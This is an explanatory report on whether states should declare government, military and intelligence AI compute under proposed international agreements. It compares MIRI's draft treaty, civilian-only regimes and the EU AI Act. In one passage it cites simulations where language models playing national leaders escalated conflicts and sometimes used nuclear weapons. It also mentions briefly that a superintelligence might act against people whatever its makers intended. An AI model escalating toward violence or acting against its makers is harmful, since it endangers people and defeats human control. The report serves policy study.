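# Declaring government and military AI compute under international agreements

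## What government AI compute is and what declaring it would mean

AI compute is the hardware used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It consists of specialized chips, most of them descended from graphics processors, and the data centers that house, power and cool them. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would require governments to report how much of this hardware they hold and where it is, but no such agreement is yet in force. Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold some of the hardware, and the proposals differ on whether governments would have to report that part.

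The case for counting hardware rests on its being physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips have to be made in factories, and a very small number of firms dominate the key steps. Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of these chips in one large building that draws a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide and fairly easy to measure. The paper suggests an international registry of AI chips as one way to use these facts. It also acknowledges that specialized military AI may need little compute. Other states could therefore learn about a government's capacity to train and run large models from a register of big data centers, but almost nothing about, say, the targeting software on a drone.

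### How a state can hold AI compute

The simplest way for a government to get AI compute for its military is to buy a machine and put it on a military site. In 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that it had ordered a classified AI supercomputer from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange for the Mont-Valérien fort in Suresnes, outside Paris. The ministry has since inaugurated it under the name Asgard. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, the ministry plans to use it for models that cannot leave a secure environment.

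Governments also keep computers at national laboratories. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, serves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear warheads. NNSA (2024) announced a verified speed of 1.742 exaFLOPS, or 1.742 quintillion calculations per second, which made El Capitan the fastest computer in the world at the time. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States need not test them. Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online* puts the cost at $600 million and lists weapon design and other classified tasks among its uses. The government publicizes the machine but keeps the work on it secret. Other classified machines never appear in the public rankings.

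A government can also have a cloud company provide data centers and chips that are reserved for government use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs separate "regions" (groups of data centers operated as a unit) for American government customers: one for Top Secret work, one for Secret, and one called GovCloud for sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across these regions, with construction due to start in 2026. Heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes the regions as physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud.

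Finally, an agency can rent capacity from an ordinary cloud provider, on servers that a retailer may use an hour later. This is the hardest form to document. Amazon says more than 11,000 government agencies use its cloud, but it does not report how many use the reserved regions and how many use the shared servers.

In this report, state compute means AI compute that a government owns, or that a provider reserves for it under contract, including military and intelligence holdings. Asgard, El Capitan and the classified AWS regions all qualify, if their chips count as AI chips. Time rented on a shared server doesn't count, so a ministry could avoid declaring some of its computing by moving work from a declared data center to shared servers. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud providers to report the computing that customers use for training, which would cover some of this gap.

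### Where state compute shades into private compute

Private ownership alone does not make a case difficult. The Australian government has hired AWS to set up a Top Secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over a decade, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services*. AWS will build and run it, as iTnews' *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud* reports, and Tech Monitor adds that the deal provides for three new data centers at undisclosed locations. A company operates the machines, but they exist for the state's use, so under the definition above they are state compute. (Whether Canberra would want to tell anyone where they are is another matter.)

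The data center the US Army is planning at Fort Bliss, a base beside El Paso in Texas, is much harder to classify. In January 2026 the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) invited companies to lease spare land at four bases for fifty years. Each company would finance, own and operate a commercial data center on the land, and the project had to be viable without any Army contribution. In March the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for exclusive negotiations over about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). So far the arrangement looks like a commercial lease.

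The rent complicates this. An Army spokesperson told the news site Truthout that the Army would take payment in computing instead of cash, receiving "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities", and that the developers could sell excess capacity on the commercial market. The spokesperson also described the sites as commercial data centers (Truthout, *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army's portion is for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms.

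Suppose the United States had to declare its state compute and the Fort Bliss data center were running. If only compute the government owns counts, the entry for Fort Bliss would be zero. If all compute on government land counts, the entry would be the whole site. Veronica Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote in May in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* that discussions had approached 2.5 gigawatts, nearly twice what Amazon plans to add for all its American government regions together. If compute reserved by contract counts, the entry would be the Army's portion, whose size neither side had announced when Truthout reported on the project. If only compute the government actually uses counts, the entry would change whenever the Army needed more or the developer found another buyer.

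Reservation seems the least bad of these tests, so the definition of state compute relies on it. But the Army and its tenant could change the reserved share by amending a contract, without moving any chips, and an inspector who visited before and after might see no difference. A sensible agreement would probably list a mixed site like this one as a whole and have the state report the reserved share separately.

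The military plans similar arrangements beyond Fort Bliss. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* explains that private entities will also own the AI data centers on Air Force land. On November 19, 2026, the Army requested proposals at nine more sites, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, this time for power plants with optional data centers, on 25-year leases (Cook, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, 2026). The Army's first preference for the data centers is a secure facility that can handle classified work, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). Even where the government owns none of the machines, it may retain regulatory authority and inspection rights on federal land, as the law firm Perkins Coie's guide *Legal and Regulatory Considerations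 for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes.

### Units for counting compute

The chip is the most direct unit for declaring compute. An inspector can count chips and, in principle, read each one's serial number. But chips differ widely in speed, so a total of 100,000 could describe the chips of a leading AI power or a warehouse of outdated ones.

The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity that accounts for differences in chip speed. It equals the capacity of one H100, a data-center chip that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip that performs 1,980 trillion counts as two H100-equivalents and one that performs 495 trillion counts as half. To compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, one can multiply each chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second,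 by the number of bits, then divide by the H100's score of 990 × 16 = 15,840.

Converting a machine's speed into H100-equivalents requires ratings at the same numerical precision. Dividing El Capitan's 1.742 exaFLOPS by the H100's 990 trillion operations per second gives about 1,760 H100-equivalents, which is far too low. El Capitan's figure comes from High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers, and its processors are many times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. An agreement would therefore have to specify which rating counts. Even a correct figure gives only the maximum speed of arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which largely determine whether ten thousand chips can train one model together. The chips' location matters less for this than it once did, because better methods of distributed training will let many data centers act as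 one, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Outsiders can estimate a data center's power capacity in megawatts from its substations and cooling equipment, without entering the building. Governments and companies already describe data centers this way. CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports that a 2025 US executive order on federal land applies to data-center projects of 100 megawatts or more. Amazon described its government expansion in gigawatts without giving a number of chips. Converting power to computing capacity takes guesswork, though. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 930,000 of them. With chips that do twice the work per watt, the same electricity would support about 1.86 million H100-equivalents.

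Cooling adds uncertainty. The Army's November request for proposals sets a target of 1.15 for power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches the computers. A 100-megawatt site delivers 87 megawatts to its computers at that ratio, but only 67 at a ratio of 1.5. Some of those computers may not be used for AI.

Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. That seems right for a known chip in a known rack, but it is too optimistic for a whole country. A workable declaration would probably give chip models and quantities, from which anyone could calculate the H100-equivalents, with megawatts as an outside check.

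### The steps of a declaration regime

A declaration is a state's formal report, to another state or an international body, of what it holds and where. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, uses "declared" to mean self-reported. On its own, a declaration is only a claim, so a regime adds procedures that make it useful to a suspicious reader.

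The parties first have to agree on which chips must be declared, above what quantity, and under whose control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests naming certain chips as AI chips and excluding the rest, and perhaps leaving out data centers that have only a few. The cutoff can be very low; one draft treaty sets it at 16 H100-equivalents. El Capitan would probably be included if the parties list chips by performance, but if they list computers by purpose, the United States could say that it bought El Capitan for physics and leave it out.

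Each state then makes a first declaration, which serves as the baseline for later ones. This might be a national total, a list of sites with the capacity of each, or a register of every chip by serial number. The baseline needs updating because data centers grow and hardware ages quickly. Arms control agreements usually handle this through data exchanges, in which the parties give one another new declarations on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format. Between exchanges, a party must send a notification when it moves, changes, adds or destroys a declared item.

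Inspections check whether a declaration matches what is at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Baker and colleagues, who deal with the use of thousands of chips over several months, divide verification into two tasks. Verifiers have to check that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centers or in hidden ones, which even a perfect count at a declared site would not help them find.

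States have long used national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection) to search for secret facilities. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence work, which also draws on human sources, among their six layers of verification. A state may be able to do this work without anyone's permission, but they call its effectiveness unclear and treat satellite images as a supplement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips through the supply chain over trying to spot secret buildings.

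Inspectors' counts will eventually differ from what a state has declared. Say a state declares 40,000 chips at a site and later notifies the others that it has moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors expect 35,000 and find 34,600. The missing 400 may have failed and been scrapped, they may be under repair, the inspectors may have miscounted, or the chips may be running at an undeclared site. The regime needs a set procedure for finding out, such as a written question, a deadline for the answer, a second visit, and a body that decides whether a breach has occurred. Baker and colleagues observe that if a state refuses to cooperate, the other parties could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach of procedure.

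A state can also do a small part of this without a treaty. For example, it could publish a national total once a year without admitting inspectors. This would be a confidence-building measure, a step such as sharing information that is meant to reduce suspicion between states and is usually voluntary or politically binding.

### Four answers

Views differ on whether governments should declare their own AI compute. One view is that they should declare all of it above an agreed size, including military and intelligence holdings, because a government could use an exempt data center for whatever the agreement forbids elsewhere. Others would exempt military and intelligence holdings and cover the rest, since states guard these most closely and might refuse any agreement that included them. A more gradual approach would begin with voluntary or partial disclosure and add binding duties once states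 have some practice and trust. The most skeptical view is that states should rely on their own intelligence gathering, because a government that intends to cheat will leave out of its declaration what the others most need to know.

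## The case for declaring all government compute

The Army's future data center at Fort Bliss is hard to classify only if an agreement treats government chips differently from other chips. The broadest proposals avoid this problem by covering every cluster of AI chips above a certain size, whether a cloud company, a university or an air force runs it. One very detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would cap the computing anyone may use to train a model, and the cap depends on knowing where the chips are.

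The argument for including armed forces and intelligence agencies is roughly that an agreement has to cover all compute, for three reasons. A large training run is as dangerous on an army's chips as on a company's. If an agreement exempts some owners, the work it forbids will move to them. And no government will accept limits on its own AI while it doesn't know what its rival's military has. Scher and colleagues don't set out the argument this way, and they never apply the second reason specifically to military sites, but their treaty text and their answers to objections support each part of it.

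### Whether ownership matters

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, because it might act against people whatever its makers intended, so an army's good intentions would not protect anyone. Article IV of their draft therefore binds governments as developers as well as regulators. Each party promises not to carry out training runs above the limits and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. In 2025, they doubted that large secret state-run AI facilities existed, but thought this might change as governments recognized the geopolitical stakes.

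How persuasive this argument is depends on which AI risk worries the reader most. People who worry mainly about governments using AI for attack or repression will care a great deal about who owns the compute, and will want state compute registered first. Those who worry mainly about reckless companies might exempt a defense ministry that has good security and no commercial deadline. Ownership is irrelevant only if the main worry is losing control of the AI system itself, which is the concern behind the MIRI draft.

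Another objection is that much government hardware has nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues accept that this may be true of some military and intelligence data centers above their threshold, but they would include them anyway because the owner of a capable machine can change what it runs without moving any chips.

### Moving the work to exempt sites

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^24 operations, monitors commercial data centers and exempts military ones. A government that wants a bigger model could buy 10,000 H100s from a company and install them on a military base, or lease the company land there to run them. At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, those chips would pass the cap in about 28 hours. The run would still be illegal, but outsiders would have no right to inspect the base.

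Article V of the draft closes a similar loophole for small clusters. It forbids parties to split up, hide or reassign chips so that they no longer count as a cluster, or to rotate small stockpiles among sites to defeat monitoring. An exemption for military owners would let a government keep a cluster undeclared by putting its lease in the military's name.

An exemption also makes evidence much less useful. Suppose a satellite photographs a new building on an air base, with a large substation and rows of cooling units. If every cluster must be on the register, analysts can check whether this building is listed. If it is not listed and inspectors find chips inside, the government has broken the agreement, even if the chips are switched off. If military sites are exempt, an unlisted cluster there is allowed, and a rival would have to prove what the machines were computing to show a violation.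 This is probably the best reason for including military sites, and it holds even for a state that expects some cheating.

Moving chips on this scale requires power, cooling and staff, and leaves records. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that even classified programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. An agreement could therefore exempt military sites from inspection but count the chips that go into them. The other parties would still need to know how many chips the military holds, and giving them that national total would already be an aggregate declaration. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for a less detailed declaration than for no declaration.

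### Rivals' suspicions

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding chips. They make this point against voluntary schemes, but it applies at least as strongly to an agreement that gives each side a legal place to hide chips. They fear that suspicion of a covert project could cause the whole arrangement to collapse.

A register would not end the suspicion by itself, since a government could leave a secret site out of it. States also sometimes accept limits while important things stay hidden. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, an example from Scher and colleagues' own commentary, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and the parties accepted limits on the rest. But the treaty offers only limited support for leaving government compute undeclared. Underground tests were a weaker substitute for some purposes,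 such as practicing an atmospheric burst, whereas a model trained on a military base would be just as capable as one trained in a commercial data center.

The demand for full disclosure also depends on what the parties want from each other. An article in War on the Rocks considers a scenario in which the United States and China keep competing but accept limited monitoring for early warning. The article describes this as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, and as most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. A government that gives up only some secrecy can tolerate a few undeclared sites, but if it has stopped its own largest training runs, a rival could win the race with just one.

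### What the MIRI draft requires

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", which means a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity that are in one place, share fast connections or work on the same job. Each party must ensure that every such cluster in its jurisdiction is in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency.

The article applies to all clusters without exception, so it covers those of governments, armies and intelligence agencies even though it does not mention them. The commentary confirms this by discussing how to monitor military data centers. The definition also lists "every supercomputer" as an example, so the United States would have to declare El Capitan.

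If an air force keeps five servers, each with eight H100s, in a building on a base, the draft covers them because together they have 40 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, the government must list them in a register that gives their location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. This is a serialized declaration, which lists each chip separately. The government must then update the register at least every 90 days.

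The government must give at least 14 days' notice before the air force sends one of the servers to another base. The technical body has to approve the move, and its inspectors may watch. A failed chip counts as a working chip until the technical body certifies its destruction, so a government could not explain missing chips by saying it had thrown them away. In an emergency, the government may move chips first for safety or security reasons and report the move as soon as practicable. The draft does not define those reasons, and an army would have many of them in a crisis.

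Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. Each government would get the location and contents of every cluster on the other's register, including the military ones. Scher and colleagues think both will insist on doing their own checking. They also see an advantage in gathering chips at known sites, where other states can watch them more easily and disable them if necessary. Article XII permits military action against AI hardware as a last resort, so a general might reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

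Even these broad terms are hard to apply to some military compute. Article V refers only to "jurisdiction", so lawyers could argue about how it applies to servers that one country's army runs on a base in another country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in a passage that Scher and colleagues quote, allows a party to request inspections anywhere under another party's "jurisdiction or control". A warship carrying 24 H100s would be over the threshold, but inspectors could hardly reach it from an international airport within 12 hours, as the draft suggests they should be able to do for any cluster.

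The 120-day deadline is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own timetable. Under that timetable, officials would locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they would have about two years to find the rest. Most of the delay would probably come from small private owners. A government has the purchase records for its own chips, so it should be able to declare them much sooner than the other chips in the country.

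### The arithmetic behind 16 chips

The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs that use a total of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23. The size of the largest unregistered cluster determines how long a cheat would need to reach each limit.

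Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers and reach half their maximum speed. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, so at half speed it performs 990 trillion, or 9.9 × 10^14. For 16 chips:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 operations take 100 times as long, about 730 days, or two years. The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

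| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore do a run that should have been monitored, but would need two years to reach the banned level. The paper calls this "somewhat impractical", which seems fair for a hobbyist or a small company, but a government can wait two years.

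A large defense ministry could also use more than one small cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hundred sets would have cost around $50 million, a small sum for such a ministry. If the ministry kept the sets apart, it would not have to register any of them. Linked together, the 1,600 chips could reach 10^24 operations in 7.3 days. Article V prohibits linking them, and the draft also restricts research into training across scattered chips, but the ministry could still legally hold the hardware for a banned run.

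The 16-chip threshold might also have to fall, and Scher and colleagues already mention 8 as a possible replacement. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the threshold to about 5 chips after one year and to fewer than 2 after two. The draft also restricts research because better methods would weaken a fixed threshold in this way.

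A less strict agreement could set a much higher threshold. If the ban started at 10^26 operations instead of 10^24, a cluster of 1,600 H100s would need the same two years to reach it, and the air force in the example could keep its 40 chips off the register without weakening the cap much. The low threshold, which covers even a single well-equipped server room on a base, follows from MIRI's very low cap on training. Governments could support including military sites without accepting that cap.

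### Lighter inspection at sensitive sites

Article VII adds continuous on-site checks of what the chips are doing. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Paragraph 5 allows the technical body to vary these methods from site to site, according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites might have more automated checking, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits.

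In their commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. They hope paragraph 5 will make the agreement easier to accept, though they still want proof that no dangerous AI work goes on at these sites. They also acknowledge that different treatment could damage the agreement if it looks unfair. It might look unfair because a country with no secret data centers would have inspectors and cameras in all its facilities, while the great powers would have sensors and an occasional escorted visit at their secret ones.

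The paragraph reduces inspection, but sites must still be declared. An intelligence agency's cluster would appear in the register with its location and serial numbers, and the technical body would send the entry to Washington and Beijing. If lighter methods could not show that a site was following the rules, paragraph 3 would require its operators to switch the hardware off.

The paragraph also leaves Article IV unchanged. Under that article, any training run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The government must also hand over the training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. The authors expect some of that data to be classified and propose access logs and safeguards against copying. Even so, an American intelligence agency would need written approval from a Chinese inspector in its own building before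 it could train a medium-sized model.

The argument about moving work to exempt sites applies to paragraph 5 too. If checks at sensitive sites are weaker, a government that means to cheat will do its training there. Automated methods therefore have to be nearly as good as inspectors, and Scher and colleagues don't think they are yet. They believe chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring, and they estimate that secure mechanisms built into the chips would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, a government with a secret data center would have to admit foreign inspectors, shut it down or leave other states with weak assurance. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on checks between rival states, proposes shortening the wait with a system that operators could fit quickly to existing data centers.

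The rules on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, are weakest for the two countries that matter most. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own bases. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to switch off a military cluster. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, suggests a way around this kind of obstacle. Under its plan for an AI inspection body, anomalies in computing data would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have historically failed to request one when the suspect had a powerful patron. The United States and China would have to agree to the trigger in advance, knowing that it could lead to inspections of their own bases.

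### How other drafts treat government compute

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of MIRI's proposal, with a different balance of power. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and has the same 16-chip threshold, 120-day register, 90-day updates and 14 days' notice. It also varies checks by a site's sensitivity, but omits the sentence about less physical access for foreign inspectors. A majority of a 15-member council can approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The register goes to an international agency, and no clause gives the two governments everything in it. This version is stricter on American and Chinese military sites, but it would tell each country less about the other's.

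MIRI has not raised the threshold in its newer texts. Its *Summary* (2026), from May, keeps the 16-chip threshold and the limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper under its original title in the proceedings of a conference on AI safety and ethics.

An older draft, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, mentions the military much more directly. It would require each party to prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above a limit of 10^24 operations. The article on reporting hardware is vaguer. Governments must report the amount and locations of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the draft does not define "large", set a schedule or require serial numbers, and this article does not include the words "civilian or military". It almost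 certainly still covers military hardware, because the next paragraph calls for a procedure that can detect secret facilities. Miotti leaves the rules for outside investigators to later negotiations.

The two limits of 10^24 are not equal, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count the higher of 16-bit equivalents and the raw total. A defense ministry's training run could therefore comply with one treaty and break the other.

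*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip registry, custody records and identity checks on buyers as part of a system for pausing large training runs. Its outline of these measures does not mention governments or armed forces, either as required to register or as exempt. A registry that followed every chip from the factory would record a defense ministry's purchases by default, though a single rule exempting official customers would remove them. Scher and colleagues list this plan, along with Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), among proposals to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

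Another idea is to monitor only military AI. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a system that would verify how much computing each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. The article is based on a position paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call for AI researchers to work with arms-control experts on such problems. They recommend research and have not drafted a treaty, so there is no threshold, register or scope clause to compare with MIRI's.

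Proponents focus on the military because armed forces are bringing advanced models into command systems, where mistakes could start or widen a war. They cite simulations in which language models, playing national leaders, escalated conflicts and occasionally used nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot reliably tell from a model's internal workings whether it would do this, but they can at least measure the computing power it uses.

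If inspectors monitored only the military, training could move to commercial data centers. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as systems that military institutions develop, operate or use. Under that definition, a model that a company trained in its own or another commercial data center and then sold to an army would count as military AI only after the training was over. Defense contractors already have partnerships with companies that could supply such models. Help Net Security names Anduril's with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin's with Meta. To catch such a model during training, inspectors would need access to the companies' data centers as well.

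## The case for exempting military and intelligence compute

Unlike a military-only scheme, some designs put companies under international rules and exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies. Supporters think that secrecy about military computing protects a country and that governments will sign a narrower agreement sooner. They also think the exemption would weaken an agreement only slightly, because companies do most of the large-scale training. The main AI laws and agreements so far also exclude military uses, although none was meant for counting chips.

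### What a rival could learn

The most obvious risk of declaring a military data center is that an enemy could attack it, and data centers are hard to protect. They can't move, they depend on substations and cooling equipment that stand in the open, and a state may have only a few large ones. If analysts use the computers to interpret satellite images or warn of a missile launch, a rival that knew the addresses could plan to disable those computers in the first hour of a war. Keeping the addresses secret makes a surprise attack less tempting, which arguably benefits both sides.

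Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on early warning, describes a less obvious risk. To check whether a training run stayed under a limit, monitors might ask about chip inventories, the links between chips, network traffic and the workloads themselves. They could also learn from the answers how fast a country can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for national-security work.

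Regular totals also reveal information. Suppose a state reports 40,000 military chips in January, 41,000 in April and 70,000 in July. A rival would then know that a big project probably began in the spring, and could search satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records for clues about it. Daley adds that the rival can store the figures and analyze them years later with better tools, so a government has to guess what its disclosures will eventually reveal.

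This problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos and biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose, so other states can count silos from outside. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who goes in to find out may see unrelated trade secrets. AI data centers are somewhere in between, because they are large and need a lot of power, but the same cluster may run a company's chatbot and an intelligence agency's analysis on the same day.

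The value of secrecy varies from site to site. France announced where Asgard would be, and the United States published El Capitan's speed, presumably because both governments wanted others to know about the machines. Leaving such a machine off a register protects very little. Those governments do keep secret the work the machines perform, how busy they are and how quickly capacity is growing. The need to protect that information is a better argument against detailed or frequent declarations than against naming a site that has already been announced. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a site that rivals have not yet noticed.

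### A regime designed for companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) deliberately left the military out of their proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They count all AI as civilian except AI built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would have to license very large training runs, the firms that carry them out, and large data centers. They suggest thresholds of 10^24 operations for a training run and 1,000 chips for a data center. The MIRI draft bans new training above 10^24 operations, whereas under this proposal a developer would only need a license.

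Licensed data centers would have to account for all data-center-quality chips they bought from manufacturers and report customers training frontier models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips.

Trager and colleagues want to start with civilian AI partly because private firms lead the field. They cite estimates that American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. They also consider civilian regulation feasible, since the leading AI countries were already discussing domestic rules that an international body could extend. They think arms control often fails and is slow even when it succeeds, so they don't want to wait for it before regulating companies.

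Commercial spending has grown enormously since then. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put US companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at over $300 billion. (Adrien Abecassis is not the Abecassis who co-authored the MIRI draft.) Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion in total on its US government regions, about a sixth of that one-year figure. A civilian-only agreement would therefore cover most of the money going into AI hardware today. It is harder to know how long that will last, and Trager and colleagues themselves describe the private sector's lead as holding "at least for now".

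The proposed enforcement methods would also work better on companies than on militaries. A company that loses access to foreign markets loses revenue, but an air force doesn't sell its models abroad. Refusing to sell it chips might hurt more, but its country's rivals probably refuse already, and its allies probably wouldn't start.

Inspection raises a similar difficulty. Trager and colleagues propose that each country's regulators inspect its own firms, because they think technical secrets would probably leak if an international body inspected the most advanced firms. The National Security Agency is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors if even OpenAI's training methods are too sensitive for them to see.

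Civil aviation is one of the models for this design. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee aviation, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. The organization's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, covers civil aircraft and excludes those in military, customs and police service. Governments must still ensure that their military aircraft have due regard for the safety of civil ones. The United States makes a similar division in nuclear inspection, accepting international safeguards on its civilian nuclear activities but excluding activities of direct national-security significance.

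These precedents show that a regime can last for decades without covering armed forces, but they don't show that an AI regime with the same exemption would achieve its purpose. Civil aviation rules make airline passengers safer even if an air force ignores the rules. But under a cap on AI training, a single exempt project could do what the cap forbids everywhere else. The aviation comparison therefore works well for an agreement on the safety of commercial products, but badly for one that tries to prevent anyone from building the most powerful models.

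Trager and colleagues also expect civilian rules to affect the military indirectly, because armed forces build on civilian technology. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues likewise find the gap between civilian and military AI unusually small, and report that many military systems use models and tools from civilian research. A model that an army buys from a licensed company has already passed the civilian checks. But the army could then train it further on its own exempt chips, and no outsider would check the result.

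None of this is an argument for permanent exemption. Trager and colleagues call military AI an extraordinarily important area to govern, warn that armies may take greater risks than firms, and want work on military rules to continue in parallel. They suggest that the organization they propose could track the location and ownership of chips for civilian AI, and that these records might later help regulate the rest. Even before then, the records could help estimate government purchases. If chipmakers reported selling a million chips in a country and its companies accounted for 900,000, the government could have bought at most roughly 100,000 from those chipmakers.

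### Where existing agreements draw the line

An exemption has to define what it covers. Drafters can base it on who is doing the work, what the work is for, or what kind of system is involved. A shared data center is a good test of each choice. For example, a defense ministry might reserve 5,000 of the 20,000 H100s that a company has in one building. The company might use the rest to run a public chatbot and to train a general-purpose model to sell to anyone, including the ministry.

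*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved, so a contractor gets the same exclusion as an army. The clause dates from the final stages of the negotiations, according to Verfassungsblog, a German website on constitutional law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording.

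The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. *Recital 24*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that defense policy is subject to public international law, but it also places systems with both military and civilian purposes under the Act. In the shared building, the Act would cover the public chatbot and any program that served both purposes, but not the ministry's targeting software. The article's military exclusion also mentions only "AI systems", while its exclusion for scientific research mentions "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, the company's general-purpose model would stay under the Act even if the ministry became its biggest customer.

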